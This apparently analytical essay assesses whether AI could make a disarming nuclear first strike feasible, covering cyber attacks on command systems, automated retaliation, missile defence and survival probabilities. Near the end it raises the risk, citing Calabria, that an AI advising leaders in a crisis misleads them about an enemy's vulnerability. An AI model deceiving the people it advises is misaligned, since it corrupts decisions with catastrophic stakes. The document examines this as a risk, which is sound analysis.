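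Nuclear command systems are much harder to hack than ordinary company networks. Governments probably protect them better than almost anything else, and use separate networks with different software and radio frequencies. Some of the equipment may not be digital. Isolating these systems from the internet helps but is not enough, as the United States and Israel showed when they sabotaged Iran's Natanz nuclear facility with the Stuxnet malware.

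An attacker trying to prevent retaliation has to block every route by which an order could get out, whereas a hacker usually needs to find only one way in. If there are ten independent routes and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one, it has only a 35 per cent chance of blocking them all. Even at 99 per cent for each route, it would fail about one time in ten. A flaw common to several routes would improve the attacker's chances, which is a good reason for the defender to vary its systems.

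The attacker would also probably need to get into the networks long before the strike and stay there undetected. If the defender noticed, it could remove the intruder, or it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin and put its forces on alert. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave some teams a way to attack an opponent's nuclear command system. Many of those teams used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of them launched a nuclear attack. This access may therefore tempt the side that has it to strike, as well as alarm the victim.

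The attacker also could not test its plan on the victim's real system, because a test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model, which would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded secret. AI could build a better model from the same information, but it could not reveal a backup radio that no spy had reported.

AI will help defenders too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, compared nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers with nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help more. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command system, although it does not treat nuclear uses of AI as a priority. A state with far better AI than its rival might still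 find flaws that the rival's own experts had missed. But its leader would have to order a nuclear strike assuming that the whole cyber attack would work the first time.

### Automating retaliation

A state that feared decapitation could let a computer order retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American strategists, have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" because new weapons leave leaders so little time to respond. In theory, automation could also make the threat to retaliate more believable, since carrying it out would not depend on a leader's willingness to risk mutual destruction.

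Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They first read a warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored him. In some cases Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

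The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the threat that left the decision to Putin.

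The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences stressing whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read all three versions.

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
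|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how likely MPs thought Russia was to use a nuclear weapon, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in charge, MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they summarise the study as showing that automation made the threats more credible. That is true of the public but not of the MPs, whose views are a better guide to how a government would react.

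The experiments concerned a threat made to protect a conquest, so they are only indirect evidence about retaliation after a disarming strike. A leader who had lost most of the country's weapons but none of its cities might not retaliate, because the attacker could then destroy the cities. An automated system would remove that choice, so it might add more credibility to a threat of retaliation than it did to the threat in the Estonian scenario, though nobody has tested this.

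The dangers of automated retaliation are clearer. Nobody would be in Petrov's position to question a false alarm, a hacker might be able to trigger a launch, and developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train the system on. The Soviet Union once used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Analysts fed it mainly information that fitted their fears, and its results contributed to a Soviet war scare in 1983.

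In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. But a person who makes the final decision may still depend on AI for nearly everything they know about the attack. Williams, writing for NTI, questions whether humans would have meaningful control if they had to rely on AI to keep up. Petrov could see that five missiles made no sense as an American first strike, but an officer who received only a computer's verdict that an attack was under way would have much less basis for doubting it.

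## Could missile defence stop the surviving missiles?

If a submarine escapes the first strike and fires, the attacker can protect its cities only by shooting down the missiles. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of a defence that could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack. But an attacker that had already destroyed most of the enemy's arsenal would face only retaliation with the remaining missiles, which strategists call ragged retaliation. Lamb and Grego list it among the smaller attacks that some experts want the United States to be able to stop.

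Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable, because every earlier step will miss something. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that defences could stop a whole arsenal, but it also accepts that they might be good enough to "mop up" the surviving missiles.

### How many warheads would land?

If a defence stops each warhead with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all n warheads is pⁿ. The table gives this chance for 20 surviving warheads and for the 64 on one Borei-class submarine.

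| Share of warheads stopped | Expected to land, out of 20 | Chance that none of 20 lands | Expected to land, out of 64 | Chance that none of 64 lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 12.8 | below 0.001% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.6 | 53% |

If 20 warheads survive the first strike and are launched at the attacker, a defence that stops 95 per cent of warheads still leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. One warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 20, the defence would have to stop 99.7 per cent of warheads. A more thorough first strike would also help. If only five warheads survived, the 95 per cent defence would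 have a 77 per cent chance of stopping them all.

Failures may not be independent, though. If one type of decoy could fool every interceptor, a defence might stop all 20 warheads in 95 wars out of 100 and none in the other five. One warhead would still land on average, and the chance of escaping unharmed would rise from 36 to 95 per cent, but the attacker would run a one-in-twenty risk of losing 20 cities.

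An interception rate that is good enough in a conventional war can be too low against nuclear weapons. Israeli interceptors reportedly stopped about 85 per cent of the ballistic missiles and drones that Iran launched in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*. That saved many lives, but the same rate against 20 nuclear warheads would let three through on average.

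### From launch to impact

A defender can try to hit a ballistic missile in its boost phase, while the engines are burning. This phase lasts three to five minutes for most intercontinental missiles. The exhaust is bright, and the missile is a single large target that hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But an interceptor must be close to the launch site to reach the missile in time, and the launch site is usually deep in enemy territory or in waters the enemy defends.

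In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives interceptors enough time to cover a whole country from a few bases. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute, so terminal interceptors must be very near whatever they protect. In the 1960s the United States designed a nationwide defence, Nike-X, around a terminal interceptor called Sprint that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Each battery covered such a small area that a large city might have needed several, and the government scaled the plan back, partly because of the cost.

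Decoys are the main difficulty in midcourse. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The victim can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors, or put the warhead itself inside a balloon. It can also give every object a different shape and temperature, so that the defender doesn't know what to look for. An interceptor's own sensors pick up the objects only about a minute before impact, and the objects appear as points of light until the last few seconds.

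The atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, so terminal defences can tell them apart. But the United States has few terminal interceptors near its cities. The Cipher Brief reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile defence programme Golden Dome, told a congressional hearing that the army's Patriot and THAAD batteries currently protect no American cities.

### The interceptors in service

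Only one system now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles, and it intercepts them in midcourse. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by steering into it. According to the American Physical Society, the interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024.

At that success rate, four independent shots would stop a warhead 96 per cent of the time. The military would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four interceptors per object, 44 could engage only 11 objects. If 20 warheads each travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defence would need 800 interceptors.

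The test record probably overstates how well the system would do in a war. In every successful test, the sun lit the target against a dark background, and only two of the 20 tests used targets with intercontinental range. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The record covers several designs, so the newest kill vehicles may do better than the average. The American Physical Society still expects that, for the next 15 years, the system will handle no more than a few unsophisticated missiles. Lamb and Grego led the society's study too, so their 2026 article isn't an independent second opinion.

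The Pentagon plans to add 21 Next Generation Interceptors, each with several kill vehicles. These and ten test missiles would cost an estimated $18 billion, or more than half a billion dollars each. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems had delayed the project by 18 months.

The navy could add interceptors faster. In a November 2020 test, one of its ships destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3, a missile designed for shorter-range threats. Conditions were highly favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position first. The fleet could eventually carry hundreds of these missiles, more than the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. But the same decoys would work against the interceptors.

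### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

Interceptors in orbit can reach missiles in the boost phase, even over central Russia or China. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. The American Physical Society calculates that an interceptor fired 65 seconds after a slow-burning missile's launch could reach it from about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so at any moment more than 99 per cent of the interceptors would be too far away to reach the missile.

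The study estimates how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to have one within reach of each North Korean missile.

| North Korean attack | Interceptors, if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile, burning for 289 seconds | 400 | 500 |
| Ten of these at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled missile, burning for about 170 seconds | 1,600 | 3,600 |
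| Ten of these at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

All these figures assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. They also leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

The solid-fuelled rows matter most for a disarming strike, because the missiles on Borei submarines and on Russia's and China's intercontinental mobile launchers burn solid fuel. The automatic column probably fits best too, because a state that had just started a nuclear war could order its interceptors to fire at anything the victim launched, without first checking whether it was a satellite launch or a test.

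New interceptors move into range roughly every 200 seconds, so the defence can treat missiles launched further apart than that as separate attacks. This makes mobile launchers easier to deal with, since each carries one missile and the survivors would probably be scattered. A submarine is much harder to defend against because it can launch several missiles within 200 seconds. Pimpale assumes it fires about one a minute, which would mean four in that time. At the rate Blair gives for American submarines, one every 15 seconds, it would fire 14.

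### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, later known as Golden Dome, to protect against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and drones from any adversary, including Russia and China. Its first goals are narrower. Lamb and Grego describe them as stopping a missile strike on American leaders or an attack by an emerging missile state, which matches the headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Protecting leaders would make the United States harder to disarm. But a system that could stop 20 North Korean missiles might also stop a few Chinese ones after an American first strike, so a rival has reason to worry about even the limited version.

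The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years, up from the $175 billion that Trump first announced. It has not published a full design, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) bases its estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years on a hypothetical system that would meet the aims of Trump's order. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, about 7,800 interceptors in orbit account for 60 per cent of that total, and they could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000.

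The two totals cover different periods and probably different systems. The Congressional Budget Office suggests that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system, or expecting other budgets to pay for part of it. The system in the office's own estimate would still not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Golden Dome is at an early stage. Congress had approved roughly $24 billion by May 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports. Jamison's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (2026) reports that the Space Force has hired a dozen companies to work on orbital interceptors and plans flight demonstrations in 2027. Guetlein has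 said the programme will not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors if they are too expensive to buy in large numbers.

### Could AI make interceptors cheap?

Pimpale argues that cost and production volume have held back missile defence more than physics has, and that AI could remove much of this obstacle by automating design, software and electronics work. Pimpale proposes combining ground-based interceptors, orbiting interceptors and lasers that sort warheads from decoys, a system a leading state might build in three to five years.

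A ground-based interceptor now costs about $70 million, but Pimpale forecasts that this will fall to about $3 million. A $21 million silo would then cost far more than the interceptor, so several interceptors would have to share a launch site. Each interceptor could carry tens of kill vehicles, some perhaps as light as ten pounds. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that hundreds of these interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

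Whether missile defence could stop the surviving missiles depends mostly on whether it can tell warheads from decoys. Suppose the missiles carry 320 warheads, and the defence has 300 interceptors with 20 kill vehicles each. Each kill vehicle hits its target 55 per cent of the time. If the defence can identify the warheads, it can send at least 18 kill vehicles at each one, and almost certainly none would land. If each warhead is accompanied by nine decoys that the defence can't rule out, it has fewer than two kill vehicles per object, and about 75 warheads would get through.

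The lasers are meant to distinguish warheads from decoys. A short pulse would boil a little material off an object's surface, and the puff of vapour would push a light balloon off course but barely move a warhead. Sorting objects this way takes much less energy than destroying them. This is the most promising part of the proposal, because a decoy heavy enough to be mistaken for a warhead would take up weight that the missile could have used for another warhead. A warhead inside a balloon would be harder to identify, since the laser would strike the balloon first.

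Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 orbiting interceptors and that a submarine missed by the first strike might fire ten missiles in quick succession, which gives a total of 100,000 interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates 1,600 interceptors per solid-fuelled missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could attempt to stop about 62 missiles at once, or 31 with two shots at each. That seems enough in principle for one Borei submarine, which carries 16 missiles. But the Society's estimate assumes orbits suited to North Korea, and interceptors in those orbits would not cover Russian submarines in the Barents Sea.

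The price is much more doubtful. Pimpale budgets $100,000 to build each one-tonne interceptor and another $100,000 to launch it, for a total of $20 billion. The table compares this with two other prices, assuming that each interceptor lasts five years.

| Basis for the price | First 100,000 interceptors | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's forecast | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Starlink communication satellites, about $3 million per tonne including launch | $300 billion | $60 billion |
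| Congressional Budget Office, $22 million each | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an even higher estimate from an American Enterprise Institute study, of up to $6 trillion for as many as 85,400 interceptors. Cheaper launches would not close the gap, because launch makes up less than 5 per cent of the Congressional Budget Office's figure. The cost depends mainly on how cheaply factories can build the interceptors. The Starlink row shows that mass production can cut costs greatly even without advanced AI, and the United States could afford $300 billion over several years. But interceptors need rocket motors and precise guidance systems that communications satellites don't, and Pimpale's figure is 15 times lower still.

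Pimpale expects AI to shift such cost comparisons more generally in favour of the leading state. But even at the essay's prices, covering one more solid-fuelled missile in a salvo would take 1,600 interceptors costing $320 million. That is 16 times the American Physical Society's estimate of roughly $20 million for an additional intercontinental missile. The real ratio is lower because the victim would also need somewhere safe to keep the missile, and a new submarine costs billions.

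### What could defeat the defences

Software that sorts warheads from decoys needs data on a rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide. The rival might have to test lookalike decoys in flight, where others could watch, but the American Physical Society notes that it could probably use unobserved ground tests for balloons that conceal warheads. AI could simulate thousands of possible decoys, but the simulations would not show which ones the rival had built. American missile defence flight tests cost $200–300 million each and have averaged fewer than one a year, so even a state with excellent software would have little real data to check it against.

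The victim could also saturate the defences by firing all of a submarine's missiles in quick succession, or by bringing two submarines so close together that the same orbiting interceptors would have to deal with both. Pimpale accepts that this might work, but points out that submarines are easier to find when they bunch together.

The surviving forces could also attack the defences, which rely on a few large radars. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind radars and heat sensors over a wide area. American research from 1963 found that disturbances much weaker than those from a nuclear explosion caused radar tracking errors averaging 4 kilometres, far too large for a kill vehicle that has to hit something about a metre long. Higher-frequency radars may still work through some of the disturbance. Pimpale replies that the survivors of a first strike would be scattered and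 poorly coordinated. That would make it hard for them to destroy satellites, but a single submarine with 64 warheads could use one against the radars without coordinating with anyone.

A defence that looks sufficient when it is ordered may be too small by the time it is ready, because a rival could see it being built and respond. Putting 100,000 one-tonne interceptors in orbit would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes, plus about 200 flights a year for replacements. Pimpale concedes that nobody could disguise this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the official three-year estimate for Golden Dome, which it considers generous, would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. The American Physical Society also warns that a rival might attack the first interceptors as they reach orbit.

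### Ways around a missile defence

Russia has developed several weapons to get past American missile defences. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo about 24 metres long that Russia says can travel at 100 knots. It could take around 40 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, but a weapon meant for retaliation doesn't have to arrive quickly. Pimpale does not consider it a major threat, because outsiders haven't confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike should destroy most of the submarines that carry it. Pimpale also expects sonar near coastal cities to detect it and ordinary torpedoes to stop it. The claim about torpedoes is weak if Poseidon is as fast as Russia says, because it would outrun most of them and the defender would have to intercept it from the front.

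Glide vehicles launch on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, so midcourse interceptors can't predict their path. Orbiting interceptors could still hit the missile during its boost phase. Glide vehicles are also so heavy that Russia's Sarmat missile, which can carry 16 ordinary warheads, can carry only three Avangard gliders. The Sarmat sits in a silo that a first strike would target.

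Cruise missiles fly low and never enter space. Pimpale expects ordinary air defences to stop them and thinks few of the aircraft or submarines able to launch them would survive a first strike. But the air defences around American cities are too sparse today to support the first claim, and a submarine that escaped could carry cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, could in theory fly almost any distance and approach from an undefended direction.

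Smuggled weapons would avoid missile defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a state could hide nuclear weapons in its rival's territory before a war. Its leaders would have to trust a few agents abroad with a nuclear weapon, perhaps for years, and its discovery could start the war they were trying to deter. These risks make smuggling unattractive to a state with safe submarines, but a state that expected to lose its submarines and missiles might accept them. The attacker would have to search its own cities to find out whether any weapons were hidden there.

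## How certain would an attacker have to be?

An attacker that destroys 99 per cent of its targets can still lose cities to the remaining 1 per cent. Imagine a rival with 300 silos, 30 mobile launchers and five missile submarines at sea. The attack destroys each silo with probability 0.99, each mobile launcher with probability 0.9 and each submarine with probability 0.95. The last two figures are much better than the open evidence supports for Russia or China today. If every failure is independent of the others,

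chance that nothing survives = 0.99³⁰⁰ × 0.9³⁰ × 0.95⁵ = 0.049 × 0.042 × 0.774 ≈ 0.0016

That is about 0.2 per cent, or roughly one chance in 600. On average, three silos, three mobile launchers and a quarter of a submarine would survive. If each silo and launcher held one warhead and each submarine carried 64, as a Borei does, an average of 22 warheads would survive, 16 of them on submarines.

Improving one part of the attack helps little while the others stay as they are.

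| Change to the attack | Chance that nothing survives |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Destroys each silo with probability 0.999 | 2.4% |
| Destroys each mobile launcher with probability 0.99 | 2.8% |
| Certain to sink every submarine | 0.2% |
| Silos 0.999, mobile launchers 0.99 and submarines 0.99 | 52% |

Missile defence could make a bigger difference than any of these. With the original probabilities, a defence that reliably stopped ten single-warhead missiles would raise the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation from 0.2 per cent to 74 per cent, because ten or fewer silos and launchers would usually survive. Most of the remaining risk would come from submarines, since at least one would escape in 23 per cent of attacks.

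Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) considered an American attack on China's DF-5 missiles, then in about 20 silos. If American intelligence had found every silo, they put the chance that no missile would survive at between 55 and 95 per cent. With the same odds per silo, the chance of destroying all of China's present 343 silos would be between 0.004 and 41 per cent. The low figure assumes about a 97 per cent chance of destroying each silo and the high figure about 99.7 per cent, and an attacker would have great difficulty telling in advance which was right.

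### Failures that happen together

In a real attack, failures would not be independent, since one warning, for example, can reach every missile crew. As with missile defence, shared causes of failure make complete success more likely, but they also make failure far worse. In the extreme case, the 300 silos would all survive or all be destroyed, as would the 30 launchers and the five submarines. The chance of complete success would rise to 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 85 per cent. The average number of survivors would stay the same, but one attack in ten would leave all 30 launchers intact.

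Shared risks also limit the chance of success. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the victim detects the attack and fires its silo missiles in time, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 per cent, however accurate the warheads are. If there is the same chance that a spy has betrayed the plan, and the same chance again that a cyber attack on the command system fails, the limit falls to 86 per cent.

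Deception is the shared cause that an attacker is least likely to notice. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled nearly every German spy in Britain. The spies' reports supported one another, and in 1944 they helped persuade German commanders that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a bigger attack near Calais. A nuclear power could similarly move decoy launchers around for years in view of its rival's satellites. The rival's software would learn to identify the decoys as real launchers, and more images of them would only increase its confidence. The rival's planners would keep using a probability of 0.9 for each launcher when the true figure was close to zero.

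Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. A defender could use AI to predict what its rival's sensors would conclude from different signals, then arrange signals that mislead them. The defender's task is also easier, because it only has to keep several wrong pictures of its force plausible, while the attacker has to settle on one correct picture of the whole force. Geist's argument is a good answer to forecasts that assume the defender does not adapt. It is weaker if the attacker's AI is much more advanced, because the defender would then be trying to fool a system that it could not build or fully understand.

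A sensor in an unexpected place can also defeat deception. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, describe decoy balloons that resemble warheads only from the front, the side that missile defence radars usually see. An American radar in South Korea could view Chinese missiles bound for the United States from behind, where the difference might show. China could disguise the decoys' backs as well, at some extra cost, but only if it thought of the problem in time.

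A deception that the attacker never suspects may save the victim's weapons, but it can't prevent the strike, because the attacker's leaders believe they have found everything. To deter, the defender has to let its rival know that decoys exist without revealing which targets are decoys. Wu (2013) similarly argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that even imperfect concealment can deter, because it leaves the other side's leaders unsure. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, exchanged the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties. China has tried to keep the locations of its silos secret, though commercial satellite images have since revealed its new silo fields.

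### How much of China's arsenal would survive?

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence must be very low, since its leaders accepted this uncertainty for decades.

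After Israel's June 2025 war with Iran, the Washington research institute CSIS published *Is the Hunt Back On?*, which reran Wu's model for China's forces in 2025 and a projected force in 2035.

| Chinese missiles attacked | Expected to survive | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| In silos, 2025 | none | accurate American submarine warheads; China does not launch on warning |
| In silos, 2035 | no more than two or three | the same, with warheads fitted to half of China's intercontinental missiles in peacetime |
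| On mobile launchers, ordinary alert | very few | most launchers are in known garrisons |
| On mobile launchers, high alert, 2030s | at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads | launchers disperse to underground sites, and American sensors keep improving |

The 2035 projection assumes that every missile brigade now in service or in development has its full set of launchers. American sensors would have several chances to detect launchers moving to their underground sites, and CSIS took the detection probabilities from Wu's 2020 study. The high-alert estimate depends more on those probabilities than on anything else, and outsiders have no good way to check them.

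The results are averages, so they don't give the chance of a perfect strike. If an average of 2.5 silo missiles survived and the failures were independent, the chance that none survived would be about 8 per cent. The silo figures also depend on China waiting for the warheads to land. CSIS's doubts about launch on warning were based partly on its count of three Chinese early-warning satellites, while the Pentagon counted five.

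CSIS leaves China's submarines out of its final count because it expects American and allied forces to confine them to home waters in a crisis. From there, even China's newest submarine missile could not reach most of the United States. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating the scale of retaliation, but an attacker that wanted no retaliation would still have to worry about the cities within range and about American bases and allies in Asia.

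The thirty warheads in the worst case would each have a yield of 425 kilotons. A missile defence with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have a 21 per cent chance of stopping all thirty. CSIS notes that an attack of this size is within the "limited" range that some advocates of missile defence want to be able to stop, so the estimate gives some support to the view that a first strike and a missile defence could work together.

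CSIS judges that it would still be dangerous for the United States to act on these figures. If it kept half its deployed arsenal in reserve to deter Russia, the United States would not have enough warheads for the attack. Conventional cruise missiles would have to make up the shortage, but they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and a war over Taiwan might already have used up many of them.

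Li and Wu argue that halving the American or Chinese arsenal would make little difference to whether Chinese weapons survive, and that American intelligence matters more. That seems right for mobile launchers and submarines, which the attacker must find. Their argument is less convincing for several hundred silos at known locations, especially when the attacker has to keep enough warheads in reserve for Russia.

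### What odds would justify a strike?

A leader who knew these probabilities would still have to decide whether they were good enough. Let G be the gain from a successful strike and L the loss from a failed one, both compared with leaving the rival alone. If the strike succeeds with probability p, its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L. That is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the strike is worth launching only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failure would be 99 times as bad, the chance must be above 99 per cent. In the table, the gain is measured by what the leader would give up for it, and a failed strike means losing five or 20 cities.

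| What disarming the rival is worth to the leader | Odds needed if failure costs 5 cities | Odds needed if failure costs 20 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Losing ten cities | 33% | 67% |
| Losing five cities | 50% | 80% |
| Losing one city | 83% | 95% |
| A 10% risk of losing one city | 98% | 99.5% |
| A 1% risk of losing one city | 99.8% | 99.95% |

In the example at the start of this section, a defence that stopped ten missiles gave the attacker a 74 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. That would be enough for a leader willing to lose five cities to be rid of the rival, if failure meant losing only five. But most failures would involve a submarine with 64 warheads, so the 20-city column fits better, and the same leader would need an 80 per cent chance.

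Few leaders would openly say that any gain was worth losing five of their own cities. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb onto one city would be "recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Denis Healey, a British defence secretary of the 1960s, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union. If he was right, the decision rule implies that Soviet leaders saw retaliation as at least 19 times as bad as success would be good.

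The rule assumes that every failed strike is equally bad, that the leader knows p, and that the rival will do nothing if left alone. A leader who expected to be struck first would accept worse odds.

No leader could know p, the chance of success, for an attack that nobody can rehearse. An engineer needs about 300 consecutive successes to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker could collect such a record for parts of the plan, such as a missile's guidance or its ability to follow trucks in peacetime. It could not test all the parts together against a resisting opponent, so it would have no record for the strike as a whole. Suppose the planners calculate a 95 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that their model contains a mistake that would ruin the strike. The real chance of success is then about 86 per cent, which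 is below the 95 per cent needed by a leader who values success at one city and expects to lose 20 cities if the strike fails.

AI could make the estimate more persuasive without making it much more reliable. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that AI may lead decision-makers in a crisis to overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's forces are. A more capable system would make fewer routine errors, but it might be better at misleading the people it advises. The risk seems especially serious here, because no exercise would reveal the software's errors. A leader could ask a second team, with its own AI, to look for flaws, but both teams would probably depend on the same satellites and spies. Glaser and Fetter gave a similar warning about human planners in 2005. They wrote that leaders who did not appreciate the uncertainties in their intelligence might launch an attack much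 less likely to work than they believed.

### Would a partial success be worth having?

Analysts disagree about whether an attacker needs a nearly perfect strike. Some think even a small chance of retaliation deters. The political scientist Devin Hagerty called this chance "first strike uncertainty" and argued that slight doubt in the attacker's mind is enough. Avery Goldstein, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to China's small arsenal. Lieber and Press disagreed, arguing that the United States could disarm China and might use that ability for coercion.

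Wu rejects both positions as extremes. In Wu's view, Lieber and Press unreasonably assume perfect American intelligence, while Goldstein is too optimistic because an attacker's uncertainty might be too small to deter it. Wu examined when foreign leaders began to treat China as able to retaliate, and concluded that they did so once China had missiles that could reach them and some ability to move and hide those missiles, without waiting for proof that the missiles worked. This history supports the idea that modest forces can deter, but China's rivals may have refrained from attacking for other reasons.

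Glaser and Fetter argue that much of the disagreement comes from confusing deterrence with damage limitation. In deterrence, a leader can stay safe by not acting, so the prospect of losing one city to retaliation would stop almost any action. In damage limitation, a leader is already in a severe crisis and thinks that a massive attack may be coming. This leader has to choose between possibly suffering a first strike and certainly suffering retaliation from whatever survives their own strike. Losing ten cities to retaliation might then be much better than losing 50 to a first strike.

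American officials have also confused the two. Clark Clifford, President Johnson's last defence secretary, claimed in a memorandum that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defences cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million lives but not at the risk of 120 million. Even so, if war were unavoidable, losing 10 to 40 million people would plainly be better than losing 120 million.

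It is also unclear how much damage an attacker would have to prevent. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Planners, who counted mainly blast damage, thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Later estimates that included fire put the number needed to kill 20 per cent of the population at 70 for the Soviet Union and 40 for the United States.

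Glaser and Fetter therefore use a range. The low end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, because the collapse of power, communications and transport could do far more harm than the explosions. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. The high end is 40 equivalent megatons. This measure raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because one large explosion spreads its damage less efficiently than several small ones.

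By this measure, the 30 surviving warheads in the CSIS estimate amount to about 17 equivalent megatons. An American strike that left them intact would have met McNamara's standard for limiting damage but not the ten-city standard.

Supporters of damage limitation have reasons besides saving lives in a war. An American president less exposed to retaliation could make more believable threats on behalf of Japan or South Korea, which might then feel less need for their own nuclear weapons. Glaser and Fetter think this benefit is small, because the conventional forces of the United States and its allies should be able to prevent a Chinese victory, and the risk of escalation would deter China anyway. They conclude that the United States should give up damage limitation because pursuing it would strain relations and encourage early escalation for little benefit. They wrote when China had only about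 45 missiles able to reach American cities. China's force is now much larger, which strengthens the technical part of their case, but their confidence in the conventional balance is harder to justify today.

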